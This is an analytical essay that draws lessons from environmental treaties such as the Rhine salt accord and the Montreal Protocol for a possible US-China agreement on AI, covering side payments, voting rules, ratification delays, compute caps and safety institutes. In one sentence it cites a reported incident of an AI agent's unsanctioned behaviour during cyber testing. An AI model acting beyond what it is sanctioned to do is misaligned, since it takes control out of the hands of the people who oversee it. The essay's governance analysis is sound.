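State-owned potash mines in Alsace, in eastern France, dumped large amounts of salt into the Rhine. The salt harmed Dutch greenhouse growers and waterworks downstream. In 1976 France agreed to cut the mines' discharges by 60 kilograms of chloride per second, starting with 20. The Netherlands would pay 34 per cent of the cost of the first stage, Germany 30, France 30 and Switzerland 6.

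France planned to pump the salt underground, but people in Alsace feared that this would contaminate their groundwater. In 1979 the French government withdrew the agreement from parliament, and the Netherlands recalled its ambassador in protest. France did not ratify it until 1983, and it entered into force in 1985. By the time the first cuts began in 1987, France had chosen to store the salt on land instead.

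In 1991 the parties replaced the plan for further fixed cuts with a cheaper one. The mines would hold back salt only when the river was too salty at the Dutch border. They stopped producing potash in 2002 as their deposits ran out. Two years later, an arbitration tribunal was still deciding how much of its advance payments the Netherlands should get back.

The money covered most of the mines' costs, but it did nothing for the people who would have lived above the salt. A payment to a government can fail if the groups that would bear the harm can block the agreement.

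### What the statistics show

In the Oslo-Seattle database, rewards had almost no correlation with whether a regime solved its problem. Breitmeier and colleagues tested a variable called "selective incentives", which presumably records whether a regime gave states benefits or penalties that depended on their behaviour. Its average correlation was 0.02 with problem-solving and 0.13 with changes in behaviour.

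With about 30 cases, a measured correlation of 0.02 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.35 to 0.38. When Breitmeier and colleagues estimated several influences at once, selective incentives multiplied the odds of a change in behaviour by about 4, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 0.7 to 24. The data are therefore too limited to show that incentives are useless. The paper does not define selective incentives, which may combine payments with penalties. An earlier study of the larger International Regimes Database listed incentives among the most important influences on compliance.

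*Regime design and cooperation* (Castro 2013) used the larger database to separate the effect of payments from that of differentiated obligations. The table summarises the results, which are adjusted for how malign and how well understood each problem was, among other factors.

| Feature of the agreement | States that joined | Average time to ratify | Compliance that the regime caused | Improvement that the regime caused |
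|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different categories of member | No clear effect | 2 to 4 years shorter, on weak evidence | More likely | Less likely, on weak evidence |
| Money towards the cost of complying | No clear effect | Nearly 5 years shorter | Less likely | No clear effect |
| Money for developing countries to attend meetings | 17.5 percentage points more | No clear effect | No clear effect | Less likely |

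Bernauer and colleagues found that treaties offering financial or technical help attracted many more members. Castro's results only partly agree, since money for compliance sped up ratification but did not clearly increase membership. Differentiated obligations seem to make a treaty easier to obey but reduce what it achieves, which is plausible if they work partly by requiring less of some states. Castro adds that countries with lighter duties have a reason to lobby to keep them. Such lobbying is easier under a fixed list of exempt countries, like the one in the climate regime, than under a rule like Montreal's, where a country loses its extra time to comply if it uses too much of the controlled chemicals per person.

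Paying states to comply is unlikely to make them comply less. The negative estimate more likely arises because governments offer money where they expect compliance to be difficult, and the statistical adjustments capture only part of that difficulty. Castro found the negative effect only among agreements that put all members in one category. The effect was indistinguishable from zero in agreements that combined payments with different categories, as the Montreal Protocol does. The compliance estimates also rest on only 66 to 88 codings, many of which describe the same regimes.

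### When a payment is likely to work

The Montreal case is consistent with these averages if payments work only under conditions that most treaties do not meet. Engineers could estimate the extra cost of converting a factory, so donors could pay for the conversion without funding what the factory would have done anyway. Donors could also provide new equipment that let the factory keep making refrigerators. HFCs were not harmless, but they solved the ozone problem that the treaty addressed.

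The donors also gained far more than they paid. The US Environmental Protection Agency had valued the protocol's benefits to the United States at 3.6 trillion dollars. Even if only 1 percent of those benefits depended on developing countries, that 36 billion dollars would be about seven times what all donors have pledged to the fund.

The other payment schemes had flaws. Residents of Alsace saw the proposed method of salt disposal as harmful. Under the Kyoto Protocol, buyers paid far more than the extra cost of destroying HFC-23, and recipients could produce more of the gas to earn more credits. The average effect of payments across dozens of regimes, including some with badly designed payments, could easily be close to zero even if well-designed payments work.

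### What an AI agreement could share

Most proposals for sharing AI concern access to models or computing power. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to people poorly served by companies. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends that donors and development banks help pay for computing power in poorer countries, with priority for uses in the public interest. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes development funds set up through the UN, the World Bank and regional banks. These would be general aid unless the recipients had to accept duties in return.

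The benefits offered as side payments differ in how widely they could spread the capability that a treaty limits, and in whether their providers could withdraw them from a state that broke its promises.

| Benefit | Could the payers withdraw it? | Could it spread the limited capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Money and training for a testing institute | Future payments only | Very little |
| Use of a model over the internet | Yes | Somewhat, if users copy the model by training another on its answers |
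| Rented computing power | Yes | Yes, unless the provider enforces the limit |
| Chips | Not easily | Yes |
| A copy of the model itself | No | Yes |

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers two ways for the members of a joint project to share a frontier model. Users could access it over the internet, or the project could transfer the model to a licensed organisation in each country. A local copy would respond faster and not depend on a foreign supplier. But every copy would be a target for thieves, and nobody could recall the copies if researchers later found a way to make the model dangerous. By contrast, when HFCs turned out to be harmful, the Multilateral Fund could at least pay for a second conversion.

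Sharing computing power conflicts most directly with a training limit. *Democratising AI* (2023) points out that restricting computing power can help prevent misuse, so anyone who provides large amounts of it should weigh the risks first. A provider could rent out enough for hospitals and universities to run existing models and refuse any job near the limit. Giving away the chips instead would leave the recipient to enforce the limit.

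The Multilateral Fund's method would suit a testing agreement best. Accountants can estimate what a country needs to spend on staff and secure computers, and a fund could pay whatever exceeds the country's existing plans. A competent institute could test the models that people in its country use without learning how to build better ones. But the United States and China, where most of the danger arises, can afford their own institutes, so the fund would do little there. An alert agreement costs so little to run that payments would hardly matter.

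### Could anyone compensate the leader?

A training limit would take away the leading state's advantage, and engineers cannot put a price on that advantage. In the earlier example of two rivals, each gained 1 unit if both kept a cap, while a strategic lead gave its holder 5 units and the other state a loss of 5. If one state already held such a lead, a cap that erased it would leave the leader 4 units worse off and its rival 6 better off. Both would therefore gain if the rival paid the leader between 4 and 6 units to accept the cap.

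The two governments would probably disagree about the numbers. If the leader thought its lead was worth 12, it would demand at least 11, and a rival that put its own loss at 5 would pay no more than 6. Money is also a poor substitute for an advantage that a government considers essential to its survival. China could instead offer the United States secure supplies of rare earths, or concessions on trade and military disputes. It would have to keep delivering them for years, and once the American lead had gone, the United States would have less power to make China continue. The two sides could reduce that risk by tightening the cap in stages, with China making a concession before each stage.

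Scholefield and colleagues report a suggestion that sharing AI may appeal to leading states that want a larger share of the world market. The prospect of a larger share might persuade American companies to supply cheap access abroad, but extra sales are unlikely to make up for losing a military advantage. A joint laboratory that developed the most powerful models would compensate the country that is behind but leave the leader worse off.

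Giving countries different obligations, such as a higher cap that preserved part of the leader's lead, could work better than a payment. The Washington Naval Treaty did something similar by allowing Japan three tons of battleships for every five that Britain or the United States could have. Japan came to resent the ratio and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty. China might accept a lower cap for a few years, but probably not permanently.

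### The case for paying states without frontier models

Payments make much more sense for states that do not develop frontier models. A training limit would cost these states little now, so they would not need much compensation. Their membership will become more valuable as better algorithms enable them to train dangerous models. Suppose the members think a particular country has a 1 per cent chance each year of hosting a dangerous training run, which would cost them 500 billion dollars. Eliminating that risk would be worth 5 billion dollars a year to them, and giving the country subsidised access to existing models might cost much less.

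*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also mentions an argument from fairness, that everyone bears some of the risk from AI and should therefore share in its benefits. But it adds that many international agreements are closer to deals, such as the one that gives countries benefits in return for the use of their genetic resources. An AI fund that worked only as a deal would favour countries with chip factories, cheap electricity or good sites for data centres, and might leave out the poorest.

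Access to AI models would persuade a government to join only if it were better than what the country could get outside the treaty. Companies already sell access to their models in much of the world, so a small discount would be a weak incentive. Members could offer things that companies have less reason to provide, such as models that work well in less common languages, or free use for clinics and schools.

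The form of payment matters as much as the amount. If the members paid governments to cancel large data centres, some governments would announce data centres just to be paid for cancelling them, as factories made extra HFC-23 to be paid for destroying it. A fixed allowance of access for each member or a cut-off date like the Multilateral Fund's would avoid this. Recipients would also worry that a foreign supplier could cut them off in a dispute unrelated to AI. The fund could buy access from suppliers in several countries and promise to suspend it only when a member broke the treaty.

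## Institutional capacity and speed

The Multilateral Fund has a committee that can refuse a grant and a staff that checks the figures behind each request, but many regimes have much less. In Underdal's theory, a regime's results depend on the difficulty of its problem and its capacity to solve it. That capacity comes from its institutions, the balance of power between states that want stronger rules and states that resist them, and the skill and energy of its leaders. States also need the means to carry out the rules at home.

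### Institutions and power in the two databases

The Oslo-Seattle project scored institutions on whether their members decide by majority, whether the institutions have fast-track options, and how large a role they give the secretariat, conference presidents and committee chairs. The table shows average correlations from Breitmeier and colleagues, calculated the same way as those for malignancy. Joint control is the extent to which members manage tasks such as monitoring together.

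| Feature | Oslo-Seattle: change in behaviour | Oslo-Seattle: progress towards the optimum | Larger database: compliance | Larger database: improvement in the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional capacity | 0.20 | 0.32 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Power in favour of pushers | 0.40 | 0.21 | −0.17 | −0.15 |
| Majority voting | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Joint control | 0.46 | 0.39 | Not tested | Not tested |

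In the Oslo-Seattle data, institutional capacity is the starting condition that best predicts whether a regime solves its problem. But it is only a slightly stronger predictor than uncertainty, which has a correlation of −0.31, and with about 30 cases the true correlation for capacity could be anywhere from roughly zero to 0.6. When Breitmeier and colleagues estimated several influences at once, one step up the capacity scale multiplied the odds of good progress by about 6, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 to 38.

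Pusher power is the strongest of these predictors of behavioural change. Each step in the pushers' favour multiplied the odds of a significant change by about 2.9 (interval 1.1 to 7.9). Powerful states may be able to make others stop a harmful practice, but solving the problem takes years of collecting data and revising targets, which institutions do. However, governments that want a regime to succeed may also give its secretariat more to do, so capacity could partly result from their commitment.

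### When majority voting helps

Suppose ten states around a lake are deciding how far to cut their sewage. One state would accept a cut of at most 5 per cent, the next 10 per cent, and so on up to 50. If all must agree, the cut is 5 per cent. If seven votes are enough, it is 20 per cent, because seven states would accept that much. But if seven states would accept at most 5 per cent and the other three up to 50, the cut is 5 per cent under either rule.

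The evidence broadly fits this example. In a 2008 study cited by Breitmeier and colleagues, Underdal found that moving from consensus to qualified-majority voting improved effectiveness mainly, and perhaps only, where the parties pushing for action were strong. The larger database shows a similar but weaker pattern for improvement in the environmental problem itself.

Voting rules alone predict little. Most estimated effects of majority voting are not statistically significant, and more of the estimated effects on problem improvement are negative than positive. Majority decisions were rare, at 12 per cent of cases in the Oslo-Seattle data and 18 per cent in the larger database. Regimes that work by consensus can also succeed. Where a problem had improved considerably under a consensus regime, experts judged the regime's influence significant or very strong in about 70 per cent of cases.

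### Pusher power depends on the conflict of interest

The negative correlations for power in the larger database seem to contradict the Oslo-Seattle results. Breitmeier and colleagues explain part of the difference by grouping regimes by how much their members' interests conflict.

| Members' interests | Pusher power and compliance | Pusher power and improvement in the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict most strongly | 0.53 | 0.09 |
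| Largely compatible | −0.14 | −0.51 |

Strong pushers are associated with higher compliance where interests conflict, presumably because laggards would otherwise refuse to act. But only the −0.51 is reported as statistically significant, and the theory doesn't explain why strong pushers would be associated with less improvement when members mostly agree. The researchers also assigned the power scores specifically for this analysis, and the pattern reversed when they measured malignancy by incentives to break the rules. The finding is plausible but needs better data.

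The models that missed every decline were better at predicting improvements. In the larger database, one model correctly predicted 82 per cent of the improvements in the problems that regimes addressed from one period to the next, although half of the improvements it predicted did not happen. Declines occurred on only one of the four measures tested, so the researchers had few to study. Still, a forecaster who relied on these factors would have had no warning that the fur seal regime was about to collapse.

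### Leadership

Neither table separates leadership from power and formal institutions, so the evidence on leadership comes mainly from case studies. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements lessons from 20 years of INEA* (Kalfagianni and Young, 2022) reviews 147 articles from a journal on environmental agreements, some of which describe how small countries such as Norway, the Netherlands and Switzerland gained influence through scientific expertise and skilful delegations.

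The United States, China and India preferred voluntary measures on mercury to a treaty. The UN Environment Programme then provided new information, especially about the mercury trade, that led many governments to reconsider their interests. According to Kalfagianni and Young, leadership based on expertise works only in combination with power and with states that have an interest in action. In this case, the power came from a change in American politics, and the European Union had pressed for a treaty from the start.

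They also report that researchers credit Mexico's presidency with the success of the 2010 climate conference in Cancún and blame Denmark's for the failure of the Copenhagen conference a year earlier. This gives Mexico too much credit, because the Cancún conference largely adopted pledges that governments had made in Copenhagen.

Young concludes that a regime can succeed without a dominant state, but needs a coalition of influential states to start it and push again at critical moments. He recommends making the coalition as broad as possible instead of stopping at a bare majority, because members have to keep carrying out the rules long after the vote.

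### How the Montreal Protocol tightens its controls

The Montreal Protocol has a quick procedure, called adjustment, for changing controls on chemicals already on its list. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

The parties must first try to agree on an adjustment by consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt it, provided that they include majorities of both the developing countries and the other countries voting. Six months after formal notice, the adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it. No parliament has to ratify it, and a state that rejects it can avoid it only by leaving the protocol.

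At a meeting in London in June 1990, the parties used both procedures. Their decision to phase out the original CFCs by 2000 was an adjustment, and it took effect in just over eight months. An amendment adding carbon tetrachloride and other chemicals took more than two years to enter into force, and it bound only the states that had ratified it. In 1992 the parties brought the CFC deadline forward to 1996 by another adjustment.

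In practice the parties have adopted adjustments by consensus. The voting rule may still have encouraged agreement, since a state that expects to lose a vote has a reason to compromise. But the record cannot show how a powerful state would behave after losing a vote.

National law has to keep pace as well. The US Clean Air Act directs the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up its schedule when the parties speed up theirs, so Congress does not need to pass a new law each time. American courts have been more cautious without such an instruction from Congress. In 2006 a federal appeals court declined to enforce a decision by the parties on methyl bromide exemptions as if it were American law.

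### Treaty delays and AI progress

The table compares how long six instruments took to enter into force. The last column assumes, as in the earlier illustration, that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year, so a fixed compute cap would weaken by a factor of 3^(*t*/12) during a delay of *t* months.

| Instrument | Adopted | In force | Delay in months | Weakening of a compute cap |
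|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal adjustment on CFCs | June 29, 1990 | March 7, 1991 | 8 | 2 times |
| Paris Agreement | December 12, 2015 | November 4, 2016 | 11 | 3 times |
| Montreal Protocol | September 16, 1987 | January 1, 1989 | 16 | 4 times |
| Montreal amendment adding chemicals | June 29, 1990 | August 10, 1992 | 25 | 10 times |
| Kyoto Protocol | December 11, 1997 | February 16, 2005 | 86 | 2,600 times |
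| Doha Amendment | December 8, 2012 | December 31, 2020 | 97 | 7,200 times |

The Doha Amendment needed acceptance by three-quarters of the Kyoto Protocol's parties, so it became binding only on the last day of the period it governed. Nguyen and colleagues note that Japan, Russia and the United States never ratified it. The European Union limited the harm from the delay by writing its target into its own law before the amendment took effect.

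AI can improve greatly in less time than the Montreal Protocol took to enter into force. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. By September 2026, 14 months later, the best model solved nearly all the problems in a revised version. A mathematics score does not measure danger, but tests of dangerous abilities could become obsolete just as quickly.

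Governments can act faster when an agreement requires little of them. They adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, and it entered into force a month later because it needed the consent of only three states. Governments could bring an AI alert agreement into force just as quickly.

### Procedures that could keep pace

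A limit on AI training or a set of shared tests would need frequent revision, so the time each revision takes matters more than the initial delay. Several existing procedures allow revisions without a new round of ratification.

| Procedure | Example | Usual minimum time from decision to effect | Can one state opt out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustment | Montreal Protocol | 6 months | No |
| Change to a technical annex | Chemical Weapons Convention | 6 months | No |
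| Tacit acceptance | MARPOL | 16 months | Yes |
| Delegated rule | EU AI Act | 3 months | No |

Under tacit acceptance, a change to MARPOL's technical rules takes effect unless objections come from a third of the parties or from parties that together have half the world's merchant tonnage. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can change the Act's compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations itself, unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within a few months. This procedure is the closest existing model for revising a compute threshold, but it relies on a parliament, a court and an executive that the United States and China do not share.

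For a testing agreement, the parties could decide once a year what the tests must cover and let experts change individual tests at any time. A compute cap is harder to revise in time. In the illustration, it would weaken by a factor of 1.7 during the six months an adjustment takes, not counting negotiating time. Among the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, the most frequent revision schedule is every couple of months, which would be faster than any procedure in the table.

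A treaty could tighten its cap by formula instead of waiting for votes. For instance, the cap might fall to a third of its previous level each year unless two-thirds of the parties voted to suspend the cut. The need to win a vote would then shift from the states that want a tighter cap to those that oppose it. The parties would still have to correct the formula if algorithms improved faster or slower than expected.

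### Would great powers accept being outvoted?

Great powers have accepted majority decisions on security, but mostly on matters that left their own duties unchanged. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty let a majority of its parties decide in 1995 how long it would last, and they extended it indefinitely. But amending the treaty requires the approval of every nuclear-weapon state that belongs to it.

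The Chemical Weapons Convention makes a similar distinction. Any member can block a change to the main duties it imposes, but the members can update the lists of chemicals more easily. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, they added the family of agents used in it to the most restricted list. At the same meeting, they adopted a Russian proposal for further additions, although Britain blamed Russia for the attack. The changes took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

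Opt-outs can make majority voting acceptable to states but reduce its effect. Three-quarters of the voting members of the International Whaling Commission can change its catch limits, but the change does not bind a member that objects in time. Norway objected to the ban on commercial whaling that the commission adopted in 1982 and still hunts whales commercially.

The United States and China might let a majority of members choose the tests in a testing agreement, but they would probably not let a majority set the cap in an agreement to limit training. In a treaty between only the two of them, a majority vote would have to be unanimous anyway. In a larger treaty, each would probably insist that no majority was valid without its own vote. A formula for the cap may be easier to accept, because both governments would know in advance what they were agreeing to.

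### Pushers and laggards on AI

The states that press hardest for global AI rules have little control over frontier models. In November 2026 Barbados hosted a Special Summit on AI Safety, where António Guterres called for a global framework within a year. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), Prime Minister Mia Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. France, Canada and the other governments that signed the Paris Call are also pressing for global rules.

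Guterres plays a role similar to the UN Environment Programme's on mercury. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports his September warning that isolated and unverifiable voluntary pauses would not solve the problem. He suggested starting with agreement on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). But he has no vote and no frontier developers to regulate.

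The United States is the main laggard on binding limits. In Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good" and said he would not allow global rules to "control and stifle" it (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). Scott Bessent told CNBC that an American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reports. On that view, slowing American developers would make the country less safe.

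A state can lead on one issue and resist action on another. Kalfagianni and Young give the example of Britain, which lagged on emissions standards but led on integrated pollution control. The United States likewise resists limits but proposed the alert channel with China.

China's position is harder to classify. In July Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards, and in Shenzhen he urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. But EconoTimes notes that the Chinese account of that meeting describes no specific safety mechanism. A country that is behind also risks less by supporting rules that would slow the leader, so China's support will be more convincing if it accepts inspections.

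The balance of power therefore favours an alert agreement but works against a training limit. The 0.53 correlation suggests that strong pushers would help most with compliance in a dispute as sharp as the one over training, but the state with the leading developers is a laggard. Its position could change, as it did on mercury, but the next presidential election is not until November 2028.

### AI safety institutes and new international bodies

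A testing agreement would depend heavily on AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test models for governments. Their initial funding differed widely. Britain gave 100 million pounds in 2023 to the taskforce that became its institute, while the American institute began in 2024 with about 10 million dollars. For comparison, OpenAI's chief executive said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than 100 million dollars.

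An institute's workload depends on what the treaty requires. Suppose a thorough test takes one team six weeks and an institute has five teams. It can then complete about 43 tests a year:

5 × 52 / 6 ≈ 43

If six developers each released four models a year, the institute would have to run 24 tests, which it could manage. But if it also had to examine each model three times during training, the total would be 96. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose requires repeated checks of this kind, so its parties would need larger institutes or quicker tests.

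Institutes also need legal powers and secure equipment. The German Marshall Fund describes the American system for reviewing models before release as strict but nominally voluntary. Secure equipment matters because a tester that cannot contain a model could cause the kind of accident it is supposed to prevent. The Fund cites a report by the British institute on unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent during cyber testing among the incidents of 2026.

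When nine countries and the European Union launched a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, China was not a member. China has required security assessments of many public AI services since 2023, but these deal largely with political content, so its regulators would need different skills to test for loss of control.

Guterres told the Security Council that the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every country a voice and the scientific panel gives them all the same evidence, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Both UN bodies have broad membership, but neither can adopt binding rules or order a test. They would score poorly on the Oslo-Seattle scale for decision rules and fast-track options. The independent oversight that Guterres wants would need a new mandate, which the United States opposes.

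The alert channel between the United States and China would need much less. To keep one officer on duty for all 168 hours of the week, each country would need at least five people working 40 hours each. The officers would also need an agreed definition of an incident and permission to disclose one quickly.

China and the US have moved faster on trade. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that their Board of Trade, which handles mutual tariff cuts, was operating by late September. But two months later, AsiaOne reported that the tariff cuts were still not final, even though they covered only non-strategic goods.

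Many countries without frontier developers cannot staff the negotiations. Kalfagianni and Young report that African countries often lack the capacity to send large delegations and struggle to agree on a common position. Participants at the Barbados summit proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies fund regional pools of AI chips. Neighbouring countries could share testers and negotiators in the same way, which would cost each of them much less than a national institute.
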